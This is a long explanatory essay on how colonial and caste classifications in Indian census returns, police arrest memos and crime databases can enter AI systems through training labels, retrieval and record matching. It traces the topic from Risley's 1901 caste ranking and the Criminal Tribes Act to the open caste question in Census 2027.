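# How colonial and caste categories in state records enter AI systems

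## State categories, administrative records and AI training

Governments sort people into named communities and write those names into police files, census returns and benefit rolls. A state classification is a category of this kind that has official rules for who belongs to it. Some state classifications last longer than the laws and theories that produced them because officials keep using the old forms and databases. AI developers now build systems on those records. India has the fullest public record of this process, from the colonial census and the Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 to the caste boxes on current police forms.

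On 29 April 2023, police in Etawah, a district of the north Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, stopped two cars and found 360 bottles of whisky. The police paperwork listed a caste for each of the five people inside: Mali, Pahadi Rajput, Thakur, Punjabi Parashar and Brahmin. One of the five asked the Allahabad High Court to quash the case. The court refused, but Justice Vinod Diwakar ordered the state's police chief to explain why officers had recorded anyone's caste. In his judgment, *Praveen Chetri Versus State of U.P. and Another* (2025), he went through the police forms box by box.

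The format for a First Information Report (FIR), the document with which Indian police formally register a serious offence, has no box for an accused person's caste, so the officer in Etawah had added it unprompted. The arrest memo does ask for caste. A blank copy of the *Arrest / Court Surrender Memo* has boxes for religion, for caste or tribe, and for whether the person belongs to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, the communities that India's Constitution lists for protection. The officer also enters complexion, dialect and tattoos, and whether the accused lives in a solid house, a thatched one or a slum. The top income band covers everyone earning over 3,000 rupees a month, which suggests that the form has been in use for a long time. At the end the officer marks yes or no against statements such as "Is dangerous" and, for a person released on bail, "is likely to commit another crime".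 Not every force uses this form. The arrest memo in Delhi Police's *Forms* (2024), which follows the criminal procedure code of 2023, has no box for caste.

Suppose a developer obtains a hundred thousand completed memos of the older kind and trains a model to predict that last mark. Each memo becomes a row and each box a column, and the words in the caste box usually become numbers. One survey file in the World Bank's microdata library, for instance, codes Scheduled Castes as 3, Scheduled Tribes as 4 and "General" as 7. The training software then searches for the combination of columns that best predicts the mark. If officers marked "likely to commit another crime" more often for people of one caste, the model will predict that mark more often for new people of that caste. The model has learned how officers judged people, and the memos contain no separate record of what those people went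 on to do.

### Caste, tribe and the official lists

Castes are ranked social identities that people have from birth and marry within, according to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021), a Google study based largely on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers. The word covers both the varna system, a fourfold hierarchy of occupations that Hindu religion prescribes, and the hundreds of actual caste groups, or jatis, within each varna. *AI-based policing*, an essay by the Indian lawyers Sonavane and Bej, draws this distinction. In Indian official usage, "tribe" refers mainly to Adivasis, indigenous communities who are outside the caste order but still marginalised by it.

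For most purposes, the Indian state uses a few broad categories. Scheduled Castes (SC) are communities that suffered untouchability, and many of their members call themselves Dalits. Scheduled Tribes (ST) are mostly Adivasi communities. Other Backward Classes (OBC) are other communities that the central and state governments list as socially and educationally disadvantaged. Sambasivan and colleagues put the population at 17% Dalit, 8% Adivasi and 40% OBC.

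OBC is the loosest of these terms. Sharma (2026) explains in *The OBC conundrum in India's Census 2027* that it is an administrative category, not the name of a caste. Articles 15(4) and 16(4) of the Constitution allow special provisions and reserved government posts for "backward" classes without defining who belongs to them. When members of the Constituent Assembly asked who would count as backward, B.R. Ambedkar, the anti-caste leader, answered that local governments would decide. The central list is therefore divided by state, each state keeps another list for its own purposes, and India has no single national list of castes. A community can be OBC on a state form but not on a central one, so the "OBC" columns in two datasets may not cover the same people.

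Denotified tribes fit the lists worst. British India declared these communities hereditarily criminal under the Criminal Tribes Act, and independent India took them off the criminal list when it repealed the Act in 1952. Many now call themselves Vimukta, meaning "freed". Sonavane and Bej write that they never received their own constitutional category, that officials scattered them among SC, ST and OBC, and that no official count of them exists. The survey file with the numeric codes reserves code 5 for denotified tribes, but none of its 120 respondents has that code. A developer who checks a model's results separately for SC, ST and OBC would still not see how it treats people from denotified tribes.

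The arrest memo records caste at two levels of detail. The caste or tribe box records the name of a specific community, while the SC/ST box records a legal status that hundreds of communities share. A model with access to community names can draw much finer distinctions than any welfare law does.

All of this is administrative data, meaning records that an authority creates in doing its work. A police officer fills in a memo to process an arrest, not to learn about caste as a survey researcher would, and the form limits what the officer can enter. On the Madhya Pradesh High Court's *Social Background Report*, a form for children in police cases, the caste choices (OC, BC, SC or ST) appear only after the word "Hindu". The form offers no such choice for a Muslim child, although many Muslim communities are on OBC lists. A count of OBC children based on these forms would therefore miss Muslim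 children from those communities.

Software makes such choices more lasting. Indian police now enter their records in a national network, the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS). According to the Press Information Bureau's *Status of implementation and operationalisation of the Crime and Criminal Tracking Network* (2026), it ran in all 17,798 police stations by February 2026 and took in about 5.86 million FIRs in 2025. Delhi Police's *CCTNS Crime and Criminal Tracking Network & Systems Registration Manual* (2019) states that the program will not accept a form until officers have filled every field marked with a red star. If an accused person already has an arrest in the system, officers can select the existing entry instead of typing a new one, so what one officer wrote can appear years later in a file on a different matter.

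### How AI systems use the records

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, software runs past cases through the formula, compares each output with the recorded outcome and shifts the parameters to narrow the gap. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the aim as mapping features x to labels y. A feature is an input, such as age, occupation or caste. The label, or target variable, is the outcome that the model learns to predict. The developer decides whether a recorded field is a feature or the target variable. "Is dangerous" on the arrest memo is a feature if the model uses it to predict who will miss a court date, and a target variable if the model is meant to make that assessment in the officer's place.

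This matters because a developer can strike caste from x and leave y exactly as it was. Crime prediction has the best-studied version of the problem. Nobody observes offending directly, so developers train on arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) writes Y* for reoffending and Y for rearrest. If police never arrest anyone wrongly, then for a group g:

P(Y = 1 | g) = P(Y* = 1 | g) × P(arrest | reoffence, g)

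In each of two imaginary communities, 10% of people reoffend. Police watch the first closely and catch half of its reoffenders, but they catch only a fifth in the second. The rearrest rates are then 5% and 2%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate members of the first community as two and a half times as risky, even though people in both reoffend at the same rate. The paper calls a gap between real and recorded outcomes "target variable bias" when the gap differs by group.

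The size of the gap depends on the offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) cites ample American evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, which police find by going out and looking, as the Etawah police found whisky at a roadside check. Adding more data does not always help. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) compared a simple and a more complex model on simulated data. The complex model always predicted arrest better but, under some assumptions, predicted crime worse. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames the people who choose rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. All three works are about American courts. The same arithmetic applies to caste, but measuring any gap in India would require Indian data.

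Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Sambasivan and colleagues mention a facial recognition service used at police stations in eight Indian states. Its makers retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars to make it work better on Indian faces. These film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, so the new data introduced another skew, toward fair skin. A language model fine-tuned on police or court documents would likewise pick up any habits of description in those documents.

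Retrieval does not change a language model's parameters. When a user asks a question, the system searches a store of documents and passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes an answer from them. An AI assistant for investigators that retrieved the Etawah FIR would receive the suspects' castes along with the bottle count, even if its developers had kept caste out of the training data.

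Systems also match records at the time of use. Entity resolution software decides which entries in different databases belong to the same person, and caste can seem useful for this. The police chief told the Allahabad High Court that officers note caste because several people in one village may have the same name. Diwakar called this "a legal fallacy" at a time when police have fingerprints, mobile numbers and both parents' names. A programmer with patchy records may find the caste column just as useful for telling two people apart. Records in India are often patchy, especially for marginalised people. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of women who share or borrow phones, and of male heads of household who answer surveys on women's behalf.

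These differences determine how much correcting the records can achieve. Rediff's *UP govt bans caste-based rallies* (2025) reported that Uttar Pradesh has ordered the caste fields removed from CCTNS and told officers to leave them blank in the meantime. Once the entries themselves are deleted from a database, no system can retrieve them or match on them there, but a model already trained on them keeps its parameters until it is retrained.

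### What makes a label inherited

An inherited label is a state classification that still shapes data used by an AI system after the classification's original legal basis or purpose has gone or changed. India's registers of habitual offenders, people whom police treat as repeat criminals, are a strong candidate. After the Criminal Tribes Act was repealed, several states passed habitual-offender laws, and police stations kept recording people's associates, habits and movements. Sonavane and Bej argue that police fill these registers overwhelmingly with people from denotified tribes, the communities once listed under the Act. They rely partly on accounts from people they spoke to whom police had rounded up before the 2019 election, and they concede that nobody has documented the full extent. If they are right, many of the same communities remain in the files, although the words "criminal tribe"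 have disappeared. The registers meet the rest of the definition only if an AI system uses them.

Much of the bias in AI does not come from inherited labels. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers built on a sample of 452 Ohio defendants and which jurisdictions across the United States then adopted. Defendants elsewhere may differ from those 452, so the scores may be inaccurate even though no old government category is involved. An inherited label can also be accurate. The officers in Etawah may have recorded all five castes correctly. Checking every entry for accuracy would leave the label in place and might even make it more usable.

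Governments keep some categories on purpose to remedy disadvantage, and these are also easy to confuse with inherited labels. Officials have to know who belongs to a Scheduled Caste to run reservations, the constitutional quotas in areas such as public employment, and to pay compensation under the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989. Diwakar wanted caste removed from police papers but made an exception for complainants in cases under that Act. After the Supreme Court ordered prisons to delete the caste column from their registers, the petitioner's own counsel asked the court to ensure that the order did not hinder the collection of national crime data (Rediff, 2024). Without any record of caste, nobody could count how often police arrest Dalits or check whether a model treats them differently.

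The kind of category a column holds depends on who relies on it now, for what decision, and under which rule, not on the column's name. A clerk may enter a woman's caste so that she can claim compensation as the victim of an attack. If a developer later uses the same entry to help score suspects, its purpose has changed and it has become an inherited label, even though the law behind the SC list is still fully in force.

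### Grades of evidence

Claims that caste has entered an AI system vary widely in how much evidence supports them, so this section uses three terms to distinguish them. A link is *documented* when a dataset description, technical paper, audit or court record shows the category in a model's training data or inputs. It is *source-linked* when the system draws on records that contain the category, but no public document shows whether the developers kept, dropped or transformed the field. It is *inferred* when the argument relies only on history, on what the software could do, or on proxies, which are attributes such as a surname or an address that reveal a person's group without naming it.

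For many Indian systems, the public evidence is at best source-linked or inferred. India's Ministry of Home Affairs states on its *Women Safety* page that linking police, prison, forensic, prosecution and court data has enabled the use of "AI/ML tools" in investigations. A tool that uses arrest memos with a caste box would be source-linked, but the ministry does not say which columns any tool reads. Delhi's newer memo has no caste box, so it gives little basis for the same classification. Sonavane and Bej warn that police registers will feed crime prediction. This is a reasonable inference because police are digitising those registers, but Sonavane and Bej name no model trained on them.

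*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024) reports that no official data exist on how Indian police forces use facial recognition, or for what purposes. Researchers who spoke to Sambasivan and colleagues said that the state collects data on a large scale but seldom releases it in machine-readable form. They said the data the public could not get included figures on imprisonment, employment and education by social group.

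## From the colonial census to today's caste lists

The caste names on Indian government forms come from official lists, most of which derive from the census. British officials first counted the population of India in 1872, though not on the same date everywhere, and from 1881 they repeated the count every ten years. They tabulated caste each time through 1931. No national government has published a full caste count since, so parts of Indian policy still rely on the 1931 figures.

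### How an answer became a category

An enumerator, usually a schoolteacher, village accountant or other literate local man, went from house to house with a printed schedule. In 1901 the schedule had a column for the caste of Hindus and Jains and the tribe or race of everyone else. The enumerator wrote down one name, but many people had no single obvious answer. A man could give the name of his caste, the smaller group his family married into, his trade, or a title his relatives had recently adopted.

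Clerks then decided which names belonged together. From 1901 they copied each person's answers onto a paper slip and sorted the slips into pigeonholes. A clerk with one slip marked "Goala" and another marked "Gopi" needed to know whether they went into the same hole. Census offices drew up indexes of caste names and synonyms to settle such questions, and the provincial census superintendent ruled on doubtful cases. His staff added up the piles and printed the totals, often under a broader heading. The tables showed how large each caste was but not what its members had told the census-taker.

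People outside the census office also influenced the census categories. According to Civilsdaily, a site for civil-service candidates, the 1931 census report noted that herding castes from different regions, among them Ahirs, Goalas, Gopis and Idaiyans, were combining under the name "Yadava". A bigger community had more political weight. Someone recorded as a Goala in one census could therefore be recorded as a Yadava in the next, even if their family and occupation hadn't changed.

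The broader headings changed as well. In 1872 some provinces tried to fit local castes into the four varnas. In 1891 the census commissioner, J.A. Baines, grouped them by traditional occupation. His successor, Herbert Risley, wanted to order them by rank.

### Herbert Risley's ranking of 1901

Risley told his superintendents to arrange castes by "social precedence", meaning the order that local Hindu opinion recognised. They asked which castes Brahmans would take water from, which ones Brahmans would serve as priests, and whose touch people thought polluting. In Bengal the answers produced seven classes with Brahmans at the top.

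Risley also argued in *The Tribes and Castes of Bengal* (1891) that caste began in race, and tried to prove it with the nasal index, the width of the nose as a percentage of its height. He claimed that castes with broader noses on average ranked lower. Anthropologists have long since abandoned the theory.

Caste associations contested the ranking. L.S.S. O'Malley, who ran the 1911 census in Bengal, reported that the petitions for new names and higher places weighed one and a half maunds, or over 50 kilograms. Edward Gait, the census commissioner that year, gave up ranking castes by precedence, but census staff went on recording their names.

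### Did the census harden caste?

Historians disagree about how much this counting changed caste. The anthropologist Bernard Cohn argued in *The Census, Social Structure and Objectification in South Asia* (1987) that the census led educated Indians to look at their own customs from the outside, as a system whose parts they could name and compare. Nicholas Dirks went further in *Castes of Mind* (2001). He argued that Indians had also identified themselves by kingdom, temple, sect and lineage, and that colonial rule made caste the one term that organised the rest, though he did not claim that the British invented it. Arjun Appadurai, in *Number in the Colonial Imagination* (1993), focused more on the totals. The Mughal emperors measured land for tax but held no known census of persons. Once the British published a size for each group, its leaders could claim seats and jobs in proportion, and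 people had a reason to belong to large groups with clear boundaries. The Yadava merger fits this account well.

Norbert Peabody's *Cents, Sense, Census* (2001) describes much older household lists, which Munhata Nainsi, a minister of the kingdom of Marwar in present-day Rajasthan, compiled around 1660. The lists broke households down by caste, and Peabody argued that Indian officials later carried the practice into early British counts. Sumit Guha assembled similar evidence from western India in *The Politics of Identity and Enumeration in India c. 1600–1990* (2003). In his view, people knew the boundaries of their communities, and fought over them, long before the British counted them. Susan Bayly's *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999) deals more with hierarchy than with counting. It traces sharper caste distinctions to the regional kingdoms that grew as Mughal power declined in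 the eighteenth century and whose rulers relied on Brahman priests and scribes.

This evidence shows that officials did not impose caste on a society without it. It is weaker evidence against Cohn and Appadurai, because Nainsi's lists covered households in one kingdom and were for its administrators, whereas the census put people all over India into comparable categories and published the results for anyone to use. The petitions of 1911 are consistent with both views, since castes evidently valued an official rank and were already organised enough to campaign for one.

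The dispute affects how well deleting caste labels from a dataset works. If official categories largely created the distinction between castes, deleting the labels should remove much of it. But Guha's and Bayly's histories suggest that caste also rests on marriage, land and occupation, in which case a model may still infer it from surnames and addresses.

### How the SC, ST and OBC lists began

Scheduled Castes are named after a schedule, or official list. The Government of India Act of 1935 provided for reserved seats in the legislatures for castes that suffered untouchability, and the Government of India (Scheduled Castes) Order of 1936 listed the castes that qualified in each province. Much of the groundwork came from the 1931 census. Its commissioner, J.H. Hutton, had told superintendents to identify "exterior castes" by asking questions such as whether higher castes would take water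 from them and whether they could enter temples or use public wells. Risley had earlier used some of the same questions to rank all castes.

After independence, the President issued a Scheduled Castes (SC) order and a Scheduled Tribes (ST) order in 1950, both drawing heavily on the lists of the 1930s. The orders are still in force, with amendments, and list groups state by state. Chandramouli (2026) points out in *Before and after popping the caste question in Census* that SC status is open only to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, while ST status has no religious limit. A Dalit who converts to Christianity therefore loses SC status, and a later record may have a different code for the same person.

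The 1951 census kept only the SC and ST counts. Vallabhbhai Patel, the home minister, and Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister, reportedly thought that a full caste count would divide a country in need of unity, according to NDTV's *Census Asks 40 Questions. Why Number 10 Is A Battleground*. This left the planners of OBC policy without current caste counts. The Kalelkar Commission, which reported in 1955 and listed 2,399 backward castes, and the Mandal Commission, in 1980, both had to work from the 1931 census.

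Mandal's commission found the OBC share of the population by subtraction. NDTV gives the figures: non-Hindu communities made up 16.16% of the population, SCs and STs 22.56%, and "forward" Hindu castes 17.58%. The commission took the forward-caste figure from 1931 because nothing newer existed. The rest were Hindu backward castes:

100 − 16.16 − 22.56 − 17.58 = 43.70

That is 52.1% of the Hindu share of the population (43.70 ÷ 83.84). The commission assumed that about the same proportion of non-Hindus were backward, which added 8.4 points and brought the total to 52%. The result is sensitive to the old census figure. If forward castes had grown to 20% of the population by 1980, the same method would have given an OBC share of about 49%. Later surveys have produced somewhat lower estimates, but no official figure has replaced Mandal's. The commission recommended a quota of only 27% because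 SC and ST quotas already took up 22.5% and the Supreme Court had set a ceiling of 50%.

The central and state OBC lists differ because different governments wrote them for different purposes. In 1961 the central government told the states to survey backward classes themselves and draw up their own lists if they wished. When it introduced OBC quotas in its own service in 1993, it initially included only castes that were on both Mandal's list for a state and that state's own list. Both levels of government have amended their lists since.

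### Why the 2011 caste returns stayed unpublished

The Socio-Economic and Caste Census (SECC) of 2011 was the first attempt since independence to record everyone's caste nationwide. State governments carried it out separately from the main census, and field staff wrote down whatever name people gave. In July 2015 the central government announced that the caste returns contained 4,673,034 distinct names. The announcement, reproduced in Business Standard's *States/UTs asked to rectify more than 1.45 crore errors*, lists castes, sub-castes, synonyms, surnames, clan names and phonetic variations among them. Officials had also found 81,958,314 errors in the returns. States had corrected 67.4 million of these, and almost half of the remaining 14.6 million were in Maharashtra.

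The cabinet appointed the economist Arvind Panagariya to chair an expert group that would sort the caste names, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves setting up of expert group to classify Caste/Tribe data*. No published classification followed. Maharashtra then went to the Supreme Court to get the OBC data, and in September 2021 the central government explained its refusal in an affidavit, which Prokerala's *SECC 2011 caste data unreliable, several entries had numbers, symbols* (2026) describes. The government said that nobody had prepared a register of castes before the survey. Several hundred entries had a number or a symbol in place of a caste, and enumerators put "X" for some households that would not state theirs. Enumerators spelled Mappila, a community in the Malabar region of Kerala, in 40 different ways, so the data listed it as 40 castes. The data contained 428,677 castes for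 Maharashtra alone, while the state's published SC, ST and OBC lists had 494 entries. The ministry concluded that the data could not support quotas in education, jobs or local elections. The court dismissed Maharashtra's petition.

The flaws were real, but the headline comparisons exaggerate them. The 494 entries cover only listed castes, so even perfect returns would have contained more names. More than 99% of the "castes" in Maharashtra had fewer than 100 people each, as one would expect if a single recording error could create a new caste. The ministry did not give the most important figure, which is how many people had a rare or garbled entry and how many had a common, recognisable one. The Wire, an Indian news site, compares the 4.67 million names with the 4,147 castes of the 1931 census, but clerks had merged variants before arriving at the 1931 total, whereas the SECC total counts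 every distinct entry. The central government was also arguing against disclosure at the time, and researchers cannot check its account without the raw file.

### Five answers and one code

Merging the variants is harder than the Mappila case suggests. The ministry's affidavit mentions "Pawar" and "Powar", which sound alike and may need grouping. But only "Powar" was listed as an OBC, and Pawar is also a common surname among Marathas, a large landowning caste.

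In an imaginary part of Maharashtra, 1,000 people each give one of five answers: 400 say "Powar", 250 say "Pawar", 50 say "Powaar", 200 say "Patil" and 100 say "Kashyap". Patil was once a village headman's title and is now a surname in many castes. Kashyap is the name of a gotra, a clan that traces itself to a mythical ancestor and has branches in many castes. In this example, 630 of the 1,000 really are Powars: everyone who said "Powar" or "Powaar", 100 of those who said "Pawar", 60 of those who said "Patil" and 20 of those who said "Kashyap". A programmer who wants all 630 under one code could add merging rules one at a time.

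| Rules in use | People coded as Powar | Correctly coded | Wrongly coded | Powars missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact spelling only | 400 | 400 | 0 | 230 |
| Plus similar sound | 700 | 550 | 150 | 80 |
| Plus surname | 900 | 610 | 290 | 20 |
| Plus clan name | 1,000 | 630 | 370 | 0 |

Matching by sound corrects the spelling of "Powaar" but loses the difference between a caste and a surname, which here determines who is on the OBC list. A surname rule usually assigns a name to the caste that most often has it locally, which leaves out the smaller castes that share it. The clan rule loses the most information, because a gotra indicates descent, and people of different castes may share one.

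The second row of the table is misleading. Its total of 700 is the closest to the true figure of 630, partly because the 150 wrong inclusions more than make up for the 80 omissions. A statistician might accept it as a population estimate, but the codes are much worse as labels for individual people, since more than one in five of those coded as Powar are not Powars. If the office keeps only the code and throws away the original answer, nobody can identify these people later. In *Why India Needs a Scientific, Transparent and Credible Caste Census*, Vidrohi proposes keeping each code traceable to the original answer and giving unmatched answers a provisional entry of their own. The office could then correct the coding rules' mistakes, although the rules themselves would be no more accurate.

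### Telangana's list of 242 castes

Before its caste survey of late 2024, the southern Indian state of Telangana compiled a list of 242 castes: 133 backward classes, 59 Scheduled Castes, 32 Scheduled Tribes and 18 others. According to NDTV, enumerators first established a person's social group and then found the caste under it. There were also options for "Others" and "No Caste". Asking for the group first helps when people from different castes use the same name. Kapu, for example, is an unreserved landowning caste, while Munnuru Kapu is on the state's backward-class list, and someone from either may just say "Kapu".

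Telangana's survey covered more than 35.4 million people, about 97% of the state's population. The India Forum's *What Telangana’s Census-Scale Survey Reveals About Caste in Modern India* (2026) presents an index of backwardness built from 42 indicators, including education, work, housing and assets. Higher scores mean greater deprivation. Scheduled Castes average 96.2, Scheduled Tribes 94.9, backward classes 85.8 and other castes 30.8. Because the survey used detailed codes, it also shows differences that a broad category would hide. Muslim communities in one backward-class subgroup score above 105, among the highest in the state, while Muslims classed with the other castes score much lower.

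The article reports that differences between the four broad groups account for 72% of the variation in the index, and presents this as evidence against the idea that inequality lies mostly within groups. The figure is weaker evidence than the article suggests, because it is based on the average scores of 242 castes and so leaves out differences between rich and poor households of the same caste. The article itself cites research from Bihar that found most of the inequality within individual castes.

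Drawing up a caste list before a survey also means settling disputes over its categories, and it may be hard to tell from the finished data who lost. Bihar's survey of 2022–23 used 214 caste codes and a 215th for everyone else. Jitan Ram Manjhi, now a minister in the central government, complained to the state assembly that Bhuiyan and Musahar were one community with two codes. Under a single code, he said, it would have numbered 5.4 million and had a stronger claim on welfare. Correcting spellings would not have combined the two groups, because enumerators had entered both codes as instructed.

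### Question 10 in Census 2027

On 14 August 2026 the Registrar General of India, who runs the census, notified 40 questions for its population count. Question 10 reads "Scheduled Caste (SC)/Scheduled Tribe (ST)/Caste". The form has a fixed menu for SCs and STs. Everyone else gets an empty field with an instruction to enter a caste name "if not SC or ST in this State or Union Territory", according to Civilsdaily's *Census 2027 questionnaire notified with 40 questions and India’s first caste enumeration*. People can also choose "No Caste" or decline to declare one. Because the instruction refers to "this State", a Dalit who has moved to a state whose SC list omits her caste will have to use the open field, so the same community may appear as a code in one state and as free text in another.

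Counting was due in Ladakh and other snow-bound areas in September 2026 and follows in the rest of the country in February 2027. The Wire reports that the Registrar General considered a menu based on the central and state lists but decided against it. A home ministry official called the census "not a verification exercise, only a recording exercise" and said that an enumerator would not ask a Brahmin who claimed to be a Yadav for a certificate. There was also political pressure from the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, the Hindu nationalist organisation close to the ruling party, which objected that official lists could entrench classifications it associates with British rule. One minister conceded that the open question would probably produce results like those of 2011.

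The government's own affidavit supports opponents of the open field. In 2021 the ministry told the Supreme Court that a drop-down menu would have produced more consistent data. Prokerala's *Kharge, Rahul Gandhi write to PM Modi* (2026) reports that Mallikarjun Kharge and Rahul Gandhi, the leaders of the opposition Congress party, argued for such a menu in an August letter to the prime minister. Pronab Sen, a former chief statistician, would have preferred a much coarser question with four choices: SC, ST, OBC or other. He told Ranjan (2026), in *Census 2027*, that this would make the answers easier to tabulate. But it would also make people classify themselves under lists that, as the 1993 history shows, do not match.

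The government has not yet publicly settled who will group the open answers, or by what rules. It has promised enumerators a directory of codes for several descriptive questions, including the SC and ST ones, but that does not settle how it will group several million free-text castes. The ministry of social justice offered its central OBC list, and officials later disagreed about how the record of a June meeting should describe the offer, according to The Wire. J.K. Bajaj, who sat on a government commission on subdividing the OBCs, has heard two further proposals, one for state and district caste lists linked to the form and one for AI models to clean up the answers afterwards. Bajaj rejects the AI plan in an interview with Nair (2026), *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*. He argues that no model can correct this kind of error and that census officials have no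 legal authority to merge entries once enumerators have recorded them.

His first argument is too sweeping. Current language models can easily match spelling variants, such as "Balaja" for the caste Balija, which is one of his examples. His other examples are harder. "Modi" and "Bhandari" refer to different communities in different regions, and "Kapu" and "Telaga" sometimes mean the same caste and sometimes do not. A model could make a good guess from the district, mother tongue and occupation on the same form. But it would then be assigning someone a caste based on what similar people usually are, which is the judgement that the home ministry says the state should not make. To measure how often the guesses were wrong, officials would also need a sample of people whose caste they had confirmed by other means.

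Bajaj's legal point may be the bigger obstacle. In 2015 the cabinet asked an outside expert group to merge names, but the SECC was not part of the regular census, so that decision does not establish who may edit answers to the 2027 census.

### Whether to count at all

Chandramouli, who ran the 2011 census, understands why independent India stopped counting all castes. He says colonial censuses turned fluid identities into rigid categories and encouraged castes to compete for status. But he also thinks that stopping left a gap in the evidence. Courts now demand current figures for quotas, and governments have had to rely on a colonial census. Poonam Muttreja of the Population Foundation of India told NDTV that caste still shapes access to schooling, healthcare and nutrition, and that only a count can reveal how it combines with other disadvantages. The Telangana figures support her point,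 because a survey that didn't record caste could not have found the gap of 65 points between SCs and the unreserved castes.

In Nehru's day, opponents of counting caste feared that it would divide the public. A newer concern is that the census will record caste alongside personal identifiers. The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026) lists mobile numbers, voter ID numbers and Aadhaar, the national identity number, among the details enumerators are to ask for in 2026 and 2027. These would make it simple to match a person's caste to other government records. The Census Act of 1948 keeps individual returns confidential, and the plans do not mention giving them to ministries. However, ministries will receive census data in "machine-readable and actionable format", according to a government release on PMIndia.

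District totals would serve most of the count's supporters' purposes, including quotas and the study of deprivation, and would reveal much less about any one person. Chandramouli wants the coding rules tested before enumeration begins, and he wants a law that specifies who may use the caste data and for what. The first enumerators were due to set out eight days after his article appeared.

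## From criminal tribes to police databases

The Criminal Tribes Act of 1871 let British administrators in northern India declare a whole community criminal and register its members by name. India repealed the last version of the Act in 1952, but police still keep files on many people from the same communities. In at least one state, police have put those files into CCTNS, the national police network.

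### How the Act worked

If a provincial government believed that a "tribe, gang or class" was addicted to the systematic commission of non-bailable offences (crimes for which an accused person had no right to bail), it sent its reasons to the Governor-General's council. For a group with no fixed home, it also had to explain where it would settle the members and how they would earn a living there. If the Governor-General agreed, the province published a gazette notice that made the community a criminal tribe in law, and no court could question the notice.

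Section 7 of the Criminal Tribes Act, 1871 then let the provincial government direct a district magistrate to make a register of the tribe's members. The section did not require a member to have committed an offence. The magistrate called members to appear at a set time and place, and anyone who stayed away broke the law. Registered people had to live within fixed limits and answer roll calls. They needed a pass to leave, which could specify where they could go, for how long, and which officers they had to report to. Governments could also move a tribe into a "reformatory settlement". The preamble of *The Criminal Tribes' Act, 1871* also extends registration to "eunuchs", a colonial term for people now usually known as hijras.

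These rules created offences that only registered people could commit. A registered man who visited a cousin in the next district without a pass could go to prison, and officials could later cite his conviction as evidence that his tribe was criminal.

Supporters of the Criminal Tribes' Bill assumed that criminality was hereditary. *The Constitutional Case for a Denotified Tribes Schedule* (Singh, 2026) quotes the best-known line from the time, that these people were "destined by the usages of caste to commit crime", and attributes it to T.V. Stephens. The council's record of the *Criminal Tribes' Bill* debate does not list anyone by that name as present on 12 October 1871. The member who moved the bill was J. Fitzjames Stephen, an English jurist.

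The Act at first covered only parts of northern India. An amendment in 1897 brought longer sentences for repeat offenders and allowed officials to take children away from their parents. A new Act in 1911 applied throughout British India, let provinces notify tribes without asking the Governor-General, and authorised fingerprinting. The Criminal Tribes Act of 1924 consolidated these provisions. The Hindu's *How do habitual offender laws discriminate?* instead dates the law's extension to all of colonial India to 1924, following a 2017 national commission chaired by Bhiku Ramji Idate. The number of listed communities rose steeply in these decades.

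The Kalelkar Commission, whose OBC list came out in 1955, counted 127 groups of former criminal tribes with about 2.27 million people in 1949. Many articles give 13 million for the same 127 communities. The commission's figure is safer because it comes from an official inquiry made close to the time. Later totals are much larger partly because they also include nomadic and semi-nomadic communities. According to Singh, the Idate Commission found about 1,200 communities already on the SC, ST or OBC lists and another 268 on none of them.

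### Where the stereotype came from

Historians have mostly treated the criminal tribe as a product of colonial rule. Radhika Singha's *A Despotism of Law* (1998) examines an earlier British campaign against "thugs", alleged gangs of highway stranglers. An Act of 1836 imposed life imprisonment on anyone who had belonged to such a gang, so prosecutors no longer had to link a prisoner to a particular murder. Singha writes, in a passage quoted in *Settled Habits, New Tricks* (Bokil, Khare and colleagues, 2021), that convicting someone of belonging to a vaguely defined criminal group was far easier than proving what that person had done.

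In *Disciplining and Policing the "Criminals by Birth"* (1990), Sanjay Nigam argues that officials in northern India fitted scattered groups with little in common into one stereotype, which colonial ethnography made respectable. Meena Radhakrishna's *Dishonoured by History* (2001) pays more attention to economics. Her main case is the Koravas of southern India, who carried salt and grain inland on pack animals until railways and British salt policy ruined much of the trade. Officials then regarded people who still travelled but no longer had an obvious income as thieves. Radhakrishna also shows that the settlements supplied employers with cheap, closely supervised labour.

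Anastasia Piliavsky argues that the stereotype of people born to rob was already old in India when the British adopted it. *The "Criminal Tribe" in India before the British* (2015) collects descriptions of robber castes from ancient legal texts, folktales, Jain and Buddhist stories, Mughal sources and early European travellers. She doesn't deny the violence that followed from the colonial law.

Piliavsky's texts are good evidence that the idea of a criminal caste is old, but they describe no state that registered every member of such a caste and made them carry passes. The colonial Act added the register, which let an officer know that a man he had never met was officially a criminal. Singha, Nigam and Radhakrishna are strongest on how this system worked. The dispute matters for reform because, if Piliavsky is right, police can believe that a caste is criminal without a colonial form, and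 may keep acting on that belief after the form is gone.

### Convictions replace birth

A government committee reviewed the Act in 1949–50 and recommended repealing it and passing a central law for all habitual offenders "without any distinction based on caste, creed, or birth", as The Hindu quotes it. Parliament repealed the Act in 1952. States passed the replacement laws themselves, some before the repeal. Madras had one by 1948, which the central government extended to Delhi in 1951. Rajasthan followed in 1953 and many other states over the next two decades.

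The new laws changed who could be registered. They define a habitual offender by convictions, so they apply to individuals. Goa's *Habitual Offenders Act, 1976* counts only what a person has done since turning 18, within a set number of years. But much of the older system remained. *The Himachal Pradesh Habitual Offenders Act, 1969* has a chapter on registration and restrictions on movement, including sections on preparing, keeping and altering the register. The Goa Act also provides for "corrective settlements".

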